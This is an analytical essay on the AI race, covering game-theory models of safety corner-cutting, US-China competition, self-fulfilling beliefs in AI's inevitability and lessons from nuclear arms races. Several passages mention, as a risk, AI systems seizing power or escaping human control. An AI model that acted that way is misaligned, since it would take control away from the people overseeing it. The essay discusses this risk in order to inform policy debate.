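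Persuasion can help ease a security dilemma because the rivals are partly wrong about each other. They can also look for moves that nobody could mistake for a threat. Rendall and colleagues give the example of permissive action links, which hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The United States shared information about them with the Soviet Union during the Cold War because neither side wanted the other to lose control of a warhead. By the same reasoning, a country that found a reliable way to keep powerful AI under control would have an interest in telling its rivals. But Jervis's account covers states that want security. It doesn't help against a state that wants to dominate the others, and a peaceful state may struggle to prove that it has no such aim.

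### A model of the race to the precipice

In the worked example, the danger has a fixed size. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race that itself produces the danger, because teams can get ahead by neglecting safety.

In this model, n teams race to build AI. Each has a random capability c between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s builds the AI first. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here e measures enmity. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

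Suppose that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to the team, so it gains εse/μ. However, it had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has only made its own AI more dangerous, which costs it ε/n. The teams stop cutting corners when the gain equals the cost, which happens at

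s = μ / (en),

or at complete safety if the formula gives more than 1.

With μ = 1, two bitter enemies (e = 1) each choose a safety level of 1/2, so the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. Five bitter enemies choose 1/5, and the chance of disaster rises to 80 per cent. But two teams with an enmity of 0.5 choose complete safety. A higher μ also reduces the danger, because the winner then depends more on skill and less on skimping on precautions.

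Enmity is probably the easiest of these quantities to change by argument, because it reflects what a team thinks its rival would do with a working AI, and the team may be wrong. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects. Merging projects would also reduce the number of teams.

Their surprising result is about information. For two bitter enemies with μ = 2, the formulas give the following risks.

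| What each team knows | Chance of disaster |
| --- | --- |
| Nobody's capability | 0 per cent |
| Only its own capability | 33 per cent |
| Every team's capability | 42 per cent |

A team that knows nothing about anyone's capability, including its own, weighs the average benefit of cutting corners, which is small in this case. A team that knows it is weak has more reason to gamble. When everyone's capability is public, the leader has to worry about the runner-up. If the leader is ahead by Δ, its safety level can be at most Δ/e, because above that the runner-up would gain by taking risks to overtake it. A close race is therefore especially dangerous when everybody knows it is close. But when μ and enmity are both low, teams that know everyone's capability can be safer than teams that know only their own.

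The dangerous information in the model is about how capable a team is. Assurance requires a different kind of information, about whether a team is keeping its word. In principle, an inspector could confirm that a company had kept to a limit without revealing how close it was to a breakthrough. Separating the two kinds of information is difficult in practice, and researchers on verification (the means of checking that a party does what it promised) are still working on it.

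The teams in this model cannot agree to stop, and one of them always builds the AI. Because these are assumptions, the model is not evidence that a race is unavoidable. It is useful for working out what would make a race less deadly if nobody managed to prevent it.

### Companies racing inside a race between countries

Hélène Landemore, a political scientist at Yale, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first minister of digital affairs, wrote *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* in September 2026, after the heads of several American companies had said publicly that AI was advancing too fast. Landemore and Tang argue that the companies cannot simply agree to slow down, because they compete with one another inside a larger race between the United States and China. The larger race also gives American companies and officials their main argument against binding regulation, "If we slow down, China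 wins," which would lose its force if the two countries reached a settlement.

Landemore and Tang think both races are stag hunts. The stag is a period of slower progress, long enough to make frontier AI safe, and the hare is the temporary lead that a company or country can gain by racing on. They hold that a shared slowdown is worth more than a lead that might ruin everyone, including the leader. The players therefore need assurance that the others will slow down too, but no world authority has to force them. That assurance requires verification and a witness every side believes, and Landemore and Tang would give the role of witness to a global citizens' assembly.

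Their account of how the two races fit together is convincing, but their claim that both are stag hunts needs more support. In the parable nobody prefers the hare, which means assuming that h is greater than 1. A government that considers the danger remote, or the prize enormous, prefers the hare and would break even a perfectly verified agreement if it thought it could escape punishment.

Cooperation requires more trust when more companies are involved. Suppose a company has four rivals and believes that each of them, independently, is 90 per cent likely to pace. The chance that all four do so is 0.9⁴, or about 66 per cent. If one defector is enough to make cooperation fail and h is 2, that is just short of the 67 per cent the company needs, so five companies with this much trust in one another could still end up racing.

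The parable also obscures a difference in how the two races can be ended. If American companies are in a prisoner's dilemma with each other, Congress can end it by passing a law that makes racing unprofitable for all of them. No legislature has authority over both the United States and China, so they have to rely on agreements that each believes the other will keep.

### The case for a prisoner's dilemma

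In July 2026, Axios called the AI race "the classic prisoner's dilemma", arguing that everyone may be safer if all slow down together but whoever slows down alone risks defeat. This also describes a stag hunt, in which a hunter who stays at his post while the others chase hares goes hungry. The race is a prisoner's dilemma only if each player would also do better by racing while the others slow down than by slowing down with them.

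Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave a reason to believe this in 2024. In a passage that *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes, he called a safety treaty fanciful, because a country that broke it might set off an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems build better AI systems at an accelerating pace. A lead of a few months could then become permanent. Hunter Ash, whom the same post quotes, argued that nuclear deterrence is a poor model for AI. Countries can keep nuclear weapons in reserve for retaliation. But if safety advocates are right, building a superintelligence is the same act as using it, so a country that keeps its promise not to build one has nothing to retaliate with. Ash concluded that deterrence cannot work unless the chance of doom is well above 50 per cent.

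The post replies with a simple calculation. Let W be the value of winning with an AI that stays under control, D the size of the loss if the winner loses control of it, and q the probability of losing control. If the other side has stopped, then building is worth (1 − q)W − qD on average and stopping is worth 0. Stopping is therefore better when

q > W / (W + D).

If the catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 50 per cent, which is roughly Ash's figure. It falls to 10 per cent if the catastrophe is nine times as bad, and to 1 per cent if it is 99 times as bad. Most people would surely regard losing human control over the future as much worse than winning is good, although one commenter pointed out that a leader who expects superintelligence to cure ageing might disagree.

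The post shows that a treaty could make sense at fairly low levels of risk, but that doesn't mean the players would sign one. If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, a player that puts the risk at exactly 10 per cent has no reason to prefer stopping unless it is certain that its rival has stopped. At a risk of 20 per cent, the post's model implies that the player must be at least 44 per cent confident that its rival has stopped. That figure assumes that losing the race is as bad as winning is good. If losing is three times as bad, the required confidence rises to 62 per cent. Ash's fear of losing therefore makes assurance harder to provide, although the post is right that it does not turn the game into a prisoner's dilemma.

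Abraham and colleagues look more closely at the prize. In their model the country that first builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can substitute for people at most cognitive tasks, gets A, and the other country gets B. If only one country accelerates, the slower one still has a probability x of coming first, where x is less than 0.5. Acceleration by either costs both of them c. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when

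(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

Suppose winning is worth 10 (A), coming second is worth 2 (B), and accelerating alone raises a country's chance of winning by 25 percentage points (x = 0.25). Accelerating alone then gains a country 2 on average, which is a quarter of the difference between A and B. If the shared cost, c, is less than 2, both countries accelerate whatever they expect of each other. Evidence of danger could change this by raising c, but so could evidence that coming second is bearable or that accelerating gains little ground. Persuasion could therefore work even if nobody believes in catastrophe.

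Players who meet repeatedly can often cooperate even in a prisoner's dilemma, because each can punish the other's cheating in the next round. Abraham and colleagues point out that AGI could end the game at any time. While AGI seems distant, a country that cheats risks many rounds of retaliation, but if AGI might arrive in the next round, retaliation may come too late to matter. Where the prize outweighs the shared harm, believing that AGI is near therefore makes cooperation harder, even though that belief usually prompts people to seek an agreement.

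### Should a country race?

The best case for racing takes the danger into account. Aschenbrenner argued that a country with a healthy lead can use part of it for safety, for example by devoting extra months to alignment, the work of making AI systems act as their makers intend. It can then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. A country level with its rival has no months to spare. Armstrong and colleagues' model supports him on this point, since the leader's level of safety rises with the size of its lead when capabilities are public.

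There are other arguments for moving quickly. Researchers may need to study advanced systems to learn how to align them, and the systems may eventually do much of the research themselves. If AI can cure diseases, more people will die the longer it is delayed. Aschenbrenner also feared that an authoritarian state with superintelligence could make its rule permanent, which is a reasonable worry about any government with such power. The political scientist Sarah Kreps, in a paper for Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), argues that accelerating AGI could make relations between the great powers more stable. Contributors to that volume disagree about whether the uncertain period before AGI or the race itself is the greater risk. If the uncertain period is, there is some reason to get through it quickly.

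In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that racing is against a country's own interest, even on many of the assumptions made by advocates of racing. They start with payoffs that an advocate would accept and revise them in three steps.

| Stage of the argument | Neither races | Racing alone | Both race | Holding back alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The advocate's view | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
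| After counting the risks of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| After doubting that the winner can dominate | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| After counting the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

They assign a lower value to a joint race because it increases several largely independent risks, including preventive war, misuse, and AI systems that seize power. Solving alignment would remove only the last of these. A race also leaves less time to establish laws and treaties. It makes safety research less useful too, because much of that research tests whether a system is too dangerous to build or release, and the results are of little use to a developer that has to keep going regardless.

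They doubt that a country could get far enough ahead to dominate its rival. Having slightly better AI may add very little to a country's military power. Getting far ahead is difficult when the rival can steal the model, learn from its outputs or sabotage the data centre. Contributors to Lawfare go further and argue that knowledge about AI leaks so easily that racing ahead often speeds up competitors.

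The game becomes a stag hunt only in the last row, where Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise the value of joint restraint from 3 to 5 because cooperation would reduce the risks and might ease tensions. Before that step, racing alone is at least as good as joint restraint. An advocate of racing can reply that this increase assumes the cooperation will work, which he doubts. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum favor the advocate by leaving the extra danger out of the payoff for racing alone, although a lone racer in a hurry could also lose control of its AI. Counting that danger would bring the game closer to a stag hunt without assuming that treaties would work. They intend the numbers only as a ranking, so it doesn't matter whether restraint is worth 5 or 4.

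Rendall and colleagues, two of whom also wrote *Against racing to AGI*, object to Aschenbrenner's plan itself. The plan requires the United States to reach superintelligence without provoking China into a preventive war, and then to intimidate or disarm a nuclear power without unacceptable losses. It also requires a government that would use its lead to work on safety. They see little sign of that in the Trump administration, which has said it seeks global dominance in AI. They add that an American monopoly on superintelligence could help a dictator in the United States.

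I find this reply persuasive against racing as a general policy, but less so against keeping a modest lead while seeking an agreement. A government could do both, provided its efforts to stay ahead did not convince the other side that the talks were a trick. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do if its opponent is certain to race. They think no opponent is certain to race, and that a country's restraint makes its opponent less likely to race.

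### What China appears to want

Advocates of racing commonly claim that China would race whatever the United States did, as *Counter considerations on AI arms races* observes. That claim amounts to setting p at zero, so whether it is true matters a great deal.

American fears of losing to China date from 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, American technology companies soon began to use competition with China as an argument against regulation. But a country can try to lead the world in AI without trying to build superintelligence before anyone else, for example by selling more AI or using it in more factories.

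Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at Cambridge, looked for signs of such an attempt in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025). Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that he found none in China's public rhetoric or in the published evidence on investment and the concentration of resources. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes him calling the story of a race between the US and China for global dominance largely a fiction, promoted almost entirely in the West. He says the real race to AGI is mainly between American companies.

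Ó hÉigeartaigh and the researcher Kristy Loke described China's aims more fully in The Wire China in 2025. The government's AI+ programme encouraged businesses throughout the economy to adopt AI, so that China could rely less on cheap exports. Most of China's influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was imminent, and its top leaders had not made AGI a national target. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke saw no sign of a major state investment modelled on the Manhattan Project.

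Rendall and colleagues reached much the same view in October 2026. They did not see the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and China was not obviously talking or acting in public as if it meant to reach superintelligence first. They also doubted that the United States had raced consistently, because it had repeatedly loosened export controls and had allowed Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

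This evidence makes it unreasonable to be certain that China is racing, but it does not rule that out. Much of it dates from 2025, and the rapid advances of 2026 may have changed minds in Beijing. A secret programme would not appear in speeches or published budgets. A few signs do suggest a race. Rendall and colleagues cite an NBC News report of October 2025 headlined "China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence", and *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* cites a Reuters report that China had told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States. The travel report matters because Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum had counted the movement of talent between countries as a sign that no race was under way. Chinese companies may also have bolder aims than their government, as American ones did before Washington took an interest.

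*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) cites evidence that Western observers have overestimated China's progress in AI. It warns that leaders who wrongly believe they are in an arms race may take risks that make a catastrophe more likely, and recommends that any government-led AGI project put serious intelligence resources into finding out how far China has progressed.

If China's government does care more about adopting AI than about inventing it, the two countries want different things from the race. If racing alone is worth only 3 to China in the worked example, instead of 5, then even with no danger, China does better to pace whenever it thinks the United States is more than 67 per cent likely to do the same. Chinese officials would then be the ones who needed assurance that the other side would pace, and they would have to weigh any American offer against remarks such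 as President Trump's "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

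## How belief in inevitability helps to bring it about

Unlike a weather forecast, a prediction about what people will do can affect the outcome. Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible artificial intelligence at Umeå University, told a Carnegie Council podcast in 2026 that the public and policymakers treat AI like the weather, as something they can prepare for but not alter. She objected that "AI is not weather," because people build it and could choose not to. If she is right, predictions that AI cannot be stopped may help keep people from stopping it.

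The sociologist Robert Merton named this effect the self-fulfilling prophecy in 1948. He defined it as "a false definition of the situation" that leads to new behaviour, which makes the false belief come true. His example was a sound bank in 1932. A rumour spreads that the bank is about to fail, and depositors withdraw their money. The bank then fails because no bank keeps all its deposits in cash, and whoever started the rumour can cite the failure as proof.

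On this definition, the belief must be false at first. If the bank had been insolvent all along, the rumour would have been a correct forecast. But once a run has started, joining it is sensible, just as leaving a stag hunt is sensible when the other hunters are leaving. Merton credited deposit insurance and other banking laws with ending such panics, which stopped when depositors no longer had to trust one another to stay calm.

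### From a claim about AI to a fact about AI

For AI, the false belief would be the claim that it is inevitable. Investors who believe this fund the companies likely to win the race, which use the money to buy chips and hire researchers. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, James O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, adds that other approaches to AI then go short of resources, so that "the future narrows to match the prediction". Governments can also commit themselves to the prediction. Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, cite a comparison of policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany, all of which presented AI as inevitable. The researchers who made the comparison argued that promises about AI lock governments in, because investments require returns and promises have to be kept.

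Rivals who believe that AI cannot be stopped hurry to build it first. In May 2015 Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. He added that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. That December they and others founded OpenAI, which became a serious competitor to Google.

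Legislators who believe the AI race cannot be stopped act on that belief by declining to regulate. Transformer reports that Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate in 2018 that restrictions on technologies such as facial recognition would leave American companies behind Chinese ones. In 2024 a website funded by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz said that a Californian bill requiring safety tests for powerful models would "let China take the lead on AI". The governor vetoed the bill, although his stated objection was that it singled out the largest models regardless of how people used them. When the next models then appear on schedule, it is easy to conclude that regulation could not have delayed them, even though none was in force.

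The belief that the AI race can't be stopped can help make it true even if some of the people involved doubt it. An investor who thinks the predictions are exaggerated may still buy shares if he expects others to bid up the price, and a sceptical company may hurry because its competitors believe them.

### What senators heard, and what one of them inferred

Legislators' reasoning is easier to examine than investors', because much of it is on the public record. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, analysed the six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Twenty-one witnesses, including Altman and Amodei, gave 15 hours of testimony. Leach recorded which interests the witnesses represented, then sorted the testimony by theme in passages of about three lines. The paper counts ten witnesses from the technology industry,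 but out of 16 participants, not 21.

Three beliefs recurred: that AI will bring tremendous benefits, that it is inevitable, and that American companies must lead because their technology carries American values. William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, said that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle", since the algorithms are public and anyone can easily send software across the world. This argument works well for existing algorithms but poorly for the next frontier model, which needs the chips that Nvidia sells. Altman contrasted giving institutions time to adjust with building a super-powerful system in secret and releasing it all at once, but did not mention the option of not building it.

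The subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, argued most clearly from inevitability. Two of the three witnesses at the second hearing, the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, had signed an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Blumenthal said of a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen." He reasoned that AI had set off a gold rush with no rules and few law enforcers.

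This was a fair description of 2023. But the senator who cited the lack of rules as a reason to expect no pause chaired the subcommittee on technology and the law, and few people were better placed to change that. He was contributing to the condition he cited, like a depositor who queues to withdraw his money and predicts that the bank will fail because so many people are queuing.

Blumenthal had ruled out a pause in AI development, but in September 2023 he and the Republican senator Josh Hawley proposed that companies should need a licence to develop the most sophisticated models. Leach therefore goes too far in concluding that Blumenthal was unwilling even to consider regulation that would slow AI or limit the companies' power.

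The hearings also don't show that industry witnesses gave the senators their ideas, as Leach suggests they did. Senator Cory Booker said at the first hearing that "there's no way to put this genie in the bottle", two hearings before Dally used the same image. Oldenburg and Papyshev admit that their study doesn't explain how such ideas reach policymakers either. Leach more convincingly points out a contradiction in the testimony, in which industry witnesses presented AI as inevitable but also as so fragile that anything more than light regulation might stall it.

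### How good were the original predictions?

Whether a prophecy fulfilled itself depends partly on how well founded it was when it was made. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) argue that predictions of a society transformed by AGI rest on assumptions that no one can test scientifically: that intelligence need not be biological, that trends from the distant past will continue, and that innovations will overcome obstacles faster than new obstacles appear.

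The second assumption is risky because different kinds of growth look alike early on. Suppose one quantity doubles every year, while another starts the same way but has a ceiling of 1,000. After t years the first is 2^t and the second is 1,000 / (1 + 999 × 2^−t).

| Year | Doubling without limit | Growth with a ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 8 | 7.9 |
| 5 | 32 | 31 |
| 8 | 256 | 204 |
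| 10 | 1,024 | 506 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 970 |

Someone with imprecise data from the first five years could not tell whether growth would continue or level off. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the doubling of coal extraction and predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Theodore Modis, a critic of such forecasts, made the opposite mistake in 2005, when he fitted a curve with a ceiling to internet use and expected it to level off at about 72 per cent. In the United States it has passed 90 per cent.

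The inventor Ray Kurzweil answers Modis by accepting that each technology levels off but arguing that a new one takes over before progress slows, so the overall curve keeps steepening. This has happened several times in computing, but that does not guarantee that a successor will always be ready. Forecasters who distrust such curves often turn to surveys of experts, which also have problems. Fisher and Severini note that only 31 per cent of the people invited to one influential survey replied, and that about 68 per cent of the respondents came from conferences the pollsters had run.

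Since Fisher and Severini wrote in January 2025, AI's progress has matched fast forecasts better than slow ones. Their argument undermines certainty on both sides, so it gives no reason to expect AI to stall. But even a perfect forecast of what AI will do if investment continues would not show that investment must continue. They conclude that if AGI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed that it was. They infer this from the pressure to be first and do not test it. Past arms races provide some evidence, because historians can now compare what each side believed with what its rival was doing.

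### Racing against a rival who is not racing

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) distinguished the dangers of talking about an AI race from those of an actual race. They warned that developers might cut corners on safety and governance, and that the risk of conflict might rise. Talk alone can cause both. For example, a developer that thinks a rival is close behind has a reason to skip tests, even if there is no rival. They also granted that the talk reflected real changes, such as companies competing for scarce researchers and China setting ambitious national goals.

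Talk of a race also affects the other side. According to Transformer, an American plan published in the summer of 2025 began by declaring that the United States was in a race for global dominance in AI. A Chinese participant at a conference in Shanghai said this made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think a country that wrongly believes it has a rival in the race may create one this way.

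The American atomic bomb project began with refugee physicists' fear that Hitler would get the bomb first. German chemists had discovered nuclear fission in December 1938. In August 1939, at the physicists' urging, Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that fission might lead to extremely powerful bombs, and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had seized.

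Germany had a uranium project, but early in 1942 its army concluded that a weapon would come too late to affect the war. The scientists who carried on never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction. The Americans did not know this, and launched a full-scale effort to build a bomb the same year. It cost about $2 billion and employed more than 100,000 people at its peak.

The fear of a German bomb was reasonable at first, since underestimating Hitler could have been fatal. The later decisions are harder to defend on the same grounds. In November 1944 an American intelligence mission found papers in Strasbourg indicating that Germany was not close to having a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project within weeks because the German threat had been his reason for joining. He appears to have been the only scientist who left for that reason. The United States tested its bomb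 in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered, and dropped two on Japan in August.

The United States built an atomic bomb because it expected Germany to build one, which Germany never did. The American project also helped to start a real race with the Soviet Union. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on fission, guessed that they were working on a bomb, and urged Stalin to begin work on one. After Hiroshima, Stalin made the bomb an urgent priority, and the Soviet Union tested one in 1949.

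The "missile gap" was a more complete mistake. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, American intelligence forecast that the Soviets could have 500 intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged these fears by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960. President Eisenhower doubted that it existed, partly because of photographs from secret flights over the Soviet Union, but he would not reveal his evidence.

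By September 1961, using satellite photographs, American intelligence had cut its estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25. Historians usually put the true number at about four, which means the gap was in America's favour. Kennedy's administration had already accelerated its missile programmes, and it later deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The Soviet Union, now far behind, put missiles in Cuba in 1962 and then built up its own intercontinental force, which outnumbered the American one by the early 1970s. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, admitted in 1967 that the United States would not have built so large an arsenal if it had known what the Soviets were planning.

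The false belief in a missile gap was only one cause of the build-up. Soviet leaders wanted parity anyway, and the American armed services competed with each other for missiles. The mistake probably made the arms race faster and larger, but the Cold War would have been dangerous without it. A race is also dangerous whatever started it. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) notes that pathogens escaped from Soviet biological weapons laboratories several times, and that early-warning systems falsely reported nuclear attacks.

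In both cases the programmes continued even after good evidence arrived. Someone who hopes to slow AI by showing that China is not racing should therefore not expect that to be enough, especially if the money has already been spent.

### When the forecast is right

Contributors to a collection of essays from Cambridge University say talk of an AI race is powerful less because it is accurate than because it can help bring the race about, according to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*. But a government deciding whether to slow down still needs to know whether the talk is accurate. Nvidia and OpenAI benefit if people think AI is unstoppable, but that doesn't show the belief is false, since smoke alarm makers also benefit from the fear of fires, which are a real danger.

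Some independent evidence suggests that the competition is real. Hardly anyone denies that American AI companies are racing one another, and the Austrian institute oiip calls the contest between the United States and China "genuinely first-past-the-post". The fear of China is also hard to dismiss as a sales pitch, because officials repeat it in private. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes journalists who found President Biden's senior advisers "unusually blunt in private" about keeping China from getting ahead. But the advisers could be sincere and still wrong, as were the Americans who feared a German atomic bomb.

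The arrival of advanced AI would not settle the matter.

| | If most people believe AI is inevitable | If few people believe it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The forecast is correct | AI arrives | AI arrives on about the same schedule |
| The forecast fulfils itself | AI arrives | AI arrives much later, or not at all |

The rows differ only in the last column. Belief in inevitability is now so common among the people who pay for frontier AI that both accounts predict each new model, so a new model doesn't support one account over the other. Better evidence comes from times and places where the belief was weaker.

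Fisher and Severini quote the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's remark that in 2007 the vast majority of his colleagues were deeply sceptical of Kurzweil's kind of optimism. The field still made great advances over the next decade, so progress did not require most researchers to believe in AGI. But people who did believe in it founded DeepMind in 2010 and OpenAI in 2015, and these companies did much to turn the research into a race to build ever larger models.

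China's leaders had not made AGI a national target, and according to Transformer, the country's AI companies invest only a fraction of what American ones do. This is what one would expect if belief drives investment, but companies that cannot buy the chips may spend less whatever they believe. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a congressional committee that limited access to computing power and capital had shaped China's approach, along with Beijing's priorities.

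A change of government in Washington provides a third test. Biden's officials feared that whoever reached AGI first would gain a lasting advantage, and they restricted China's access to chips. Several of President Trump's advisers rejected the idea that AGI was near, and one, Sriram Krishnan, called it "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". The administration then shifted its chip policy towards selling American technology as widely as possible, but it still spoke of a race and removed regulations to win it. Belief in imminent AGI seems to have affected whom the United States would sell to, but it can't have been the only reason for hurrying.

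The evidence is thin, but it suggests that belief in inevitability affects how fast AI develops and who develops it more than whether it is ever developed. Defenders of inevitability could strengthen their case by specifying who would continue if the leading companies stopped, who would fund them, and which chips they would use. Others could check that forecast without waiting to see whether AI arrives.

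### Do warnings feed the race?

Some critics think people who warn of superintelligence are making the race worse. The editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, which the AI Now Institute carries, argues that the image of an all-powerful machine makes nations compete to control it, which attracts investment and weakens the case for regulation. O'Sullivan points out that the loudest warnings come from people building the systems. He thinks that warning of catastrophe makes them seem indispensable, and that each can then point to a less careful competitor to present going faster as safe and caution as reckless.

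There is some evidence that belief in an inevitable AI race helps to bring it about. Transformer traces the Biden administration's fear of losing a race to AGI partly to think tanks funded by Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes. Russell, who had signed the call for a pause, told the Senate that AGI would be worth at least $14 quadrillion, "a huge magnet in the future pulling us forward". A senator could easily have taken this as a reason to reach AGI first.

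But a warning can contain two messages, that superintelligence would give its owner enormous power and that its owner would not be able to control it. In the worked example of the two developers, an expected harm of 2 reduces the value of racing alone from 5 to 3, so each prefers joint pacing, which yields 4. Suppose a warning raises the expected harm to 6 but also convinces both developers that a lone winner would rule the world, which raises the prize from 5 to 12. Racing alone now yields 6, more than joint pacing, so promises to pace no longer help. Without the claim about ruling the world, the same warning would have reduced the value of racing alone to −1.

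Rendall and colleagues answer the critics by developing the second message. If a superintelligence escaped human control, it might become the dominant power, so a country could come first in the race and still lose. Katja Grace, an AI researcher who takes the danger of extinction seriously, argued in Time in 2023 that AI is not an arms race and that people can talk, make commitments and check that others keep them. O'Sullivan's suspicion of people who profit from their warnings doesn't apply to everyone who warns about AI. Geoffrey Hinton, for example, one of the most cited researchers in the field, left Google in 2023 over his fears about AI.

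Oldenburg and Papyshev make a different objection, based on comparing a statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which expects superintelligence to destroy humanity, with texts by an enthusiast for AI and by a group concerned with its present harms. They found all three deterministic, since each treats the future as fixed unless people adopt its own remedy. That exception weakens the charge, because it means people can still change the outcome. The institute predicts catastrophe if development continues and calls for an international halt, which would be pointless if it thought the outcome was fixed. Merton used the term "suicidal prophecies" for predictions that prompt people to prevent what they predict, and these include successful warnings.

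## Fearing catastrophe while expecting AI to be built anyway

A warning prompts people to prevent a disaster only if they think they still can, and many people who fear advanced AI doubt that they can. *Former Anthropic researcher quits over AI safety fears* (Overton, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in September 2026, warned that AI's own developers sincerely think it could wipe out humanity within this decade. They are still building it, and in *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* the same month, Bengio complained that the companies admit to catastrophic risks but say they are locked in a race.

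Someone can fear that AI will cause a catastrophe and still expect people to build it, just as someone can dread a war while expecting governments to start it. *The history, epistemology and strategy of technological restraint* describes this expectation as the view that nobody could meaningfully slow AI even in the face of extreme risks. Fear is normally a reason to hold back, but people who are sure that AI is coming anyway see nothing to gain by holding back, so their fear becomes a reason to influence who builds AI.

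Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, gives good reasons to reject some commentators' suspicion that the companies only pretend to be afraid, either to advertise their products or to get regulators to shut out smaller competitors. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company affiliation, over half saw at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe and permanent. Company leaders also gave the same warnings before they had companies. This evidence supports the view that the fear is sincere, but it doesn't show that the companies are right to say AI cannot be stopped, which is the belief that excuses them. The digital rights group Fight for the Future, in *Don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026), believes the industry's leaders about the danger, distrusts them about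 nearly everything else, and wants strict regulation.

### What people conclude

The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic concluded that careful people should take part in building AI. Altman wanted someone other than Google to build it first. Amodei and other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 on a similar argument, that if powerful AI is coming regardless, developers who care about safety should be among the leaders. Amodei now supports pacing AI development, but on 30 November 2026 he wrote that stopping or pausing it was "both infeasible and undesirable" (quoted in Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). He argued that authoritarian states must not build AI first and that AI has great benefits, and he said he believed it could be built safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

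Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, disagree. Their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* claims that a superintelligence made with "anything remotely like current techniques" would kill everyone on Earth, according to The Decoder's *If anyone builds it, everyone dies, researchers warn*. Yudkowsky (2026) explains why in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*. Developers don't write an AI system's behaviour line by line, but run a program that adjusts hundreds of billions of numbers until the system performs well. Nobody understands what most of those numbers do. Engineers usually learn from failures, but the first failure to control a superintelligence might leave nobody to learn from it. Yudkowsky wants a treaty that would gather specialised AI chips into a limited number of data centres under international supervision.

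A government could want such a treaty without sharing his certainty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) notes that many experts put the risk of extinction at around 10 per cent, and raises the question of how governments should respond even to a risk of that size. It also acknowledges that the political will for an agreement does not yet exist.

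The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, has a plan in case there is no agreement. Lifland, who works there, wants American companies to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that they are serious, while the government tries very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. He thinks they should resume only if that fails and China seems determined to race whatever happens, and then as slowly as they can without losing. In Axios' *First look* (2026), his colleague Larsen describes spreading the development of superintelligence over "maybe a decade or so". The group disagrees with Amodei mainly about how long it will take to make superintelligence safe. Lifland expects it to take many years, which is far longer than the American lead over China.

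Accelerationists, who want AI developed as fast as possible, also expect it to be built anyway, but they welcome this. Most of them think the danger is small or that delay would cause more deaths than it prevented, and a few would consider it a success if machines replaced humanity.

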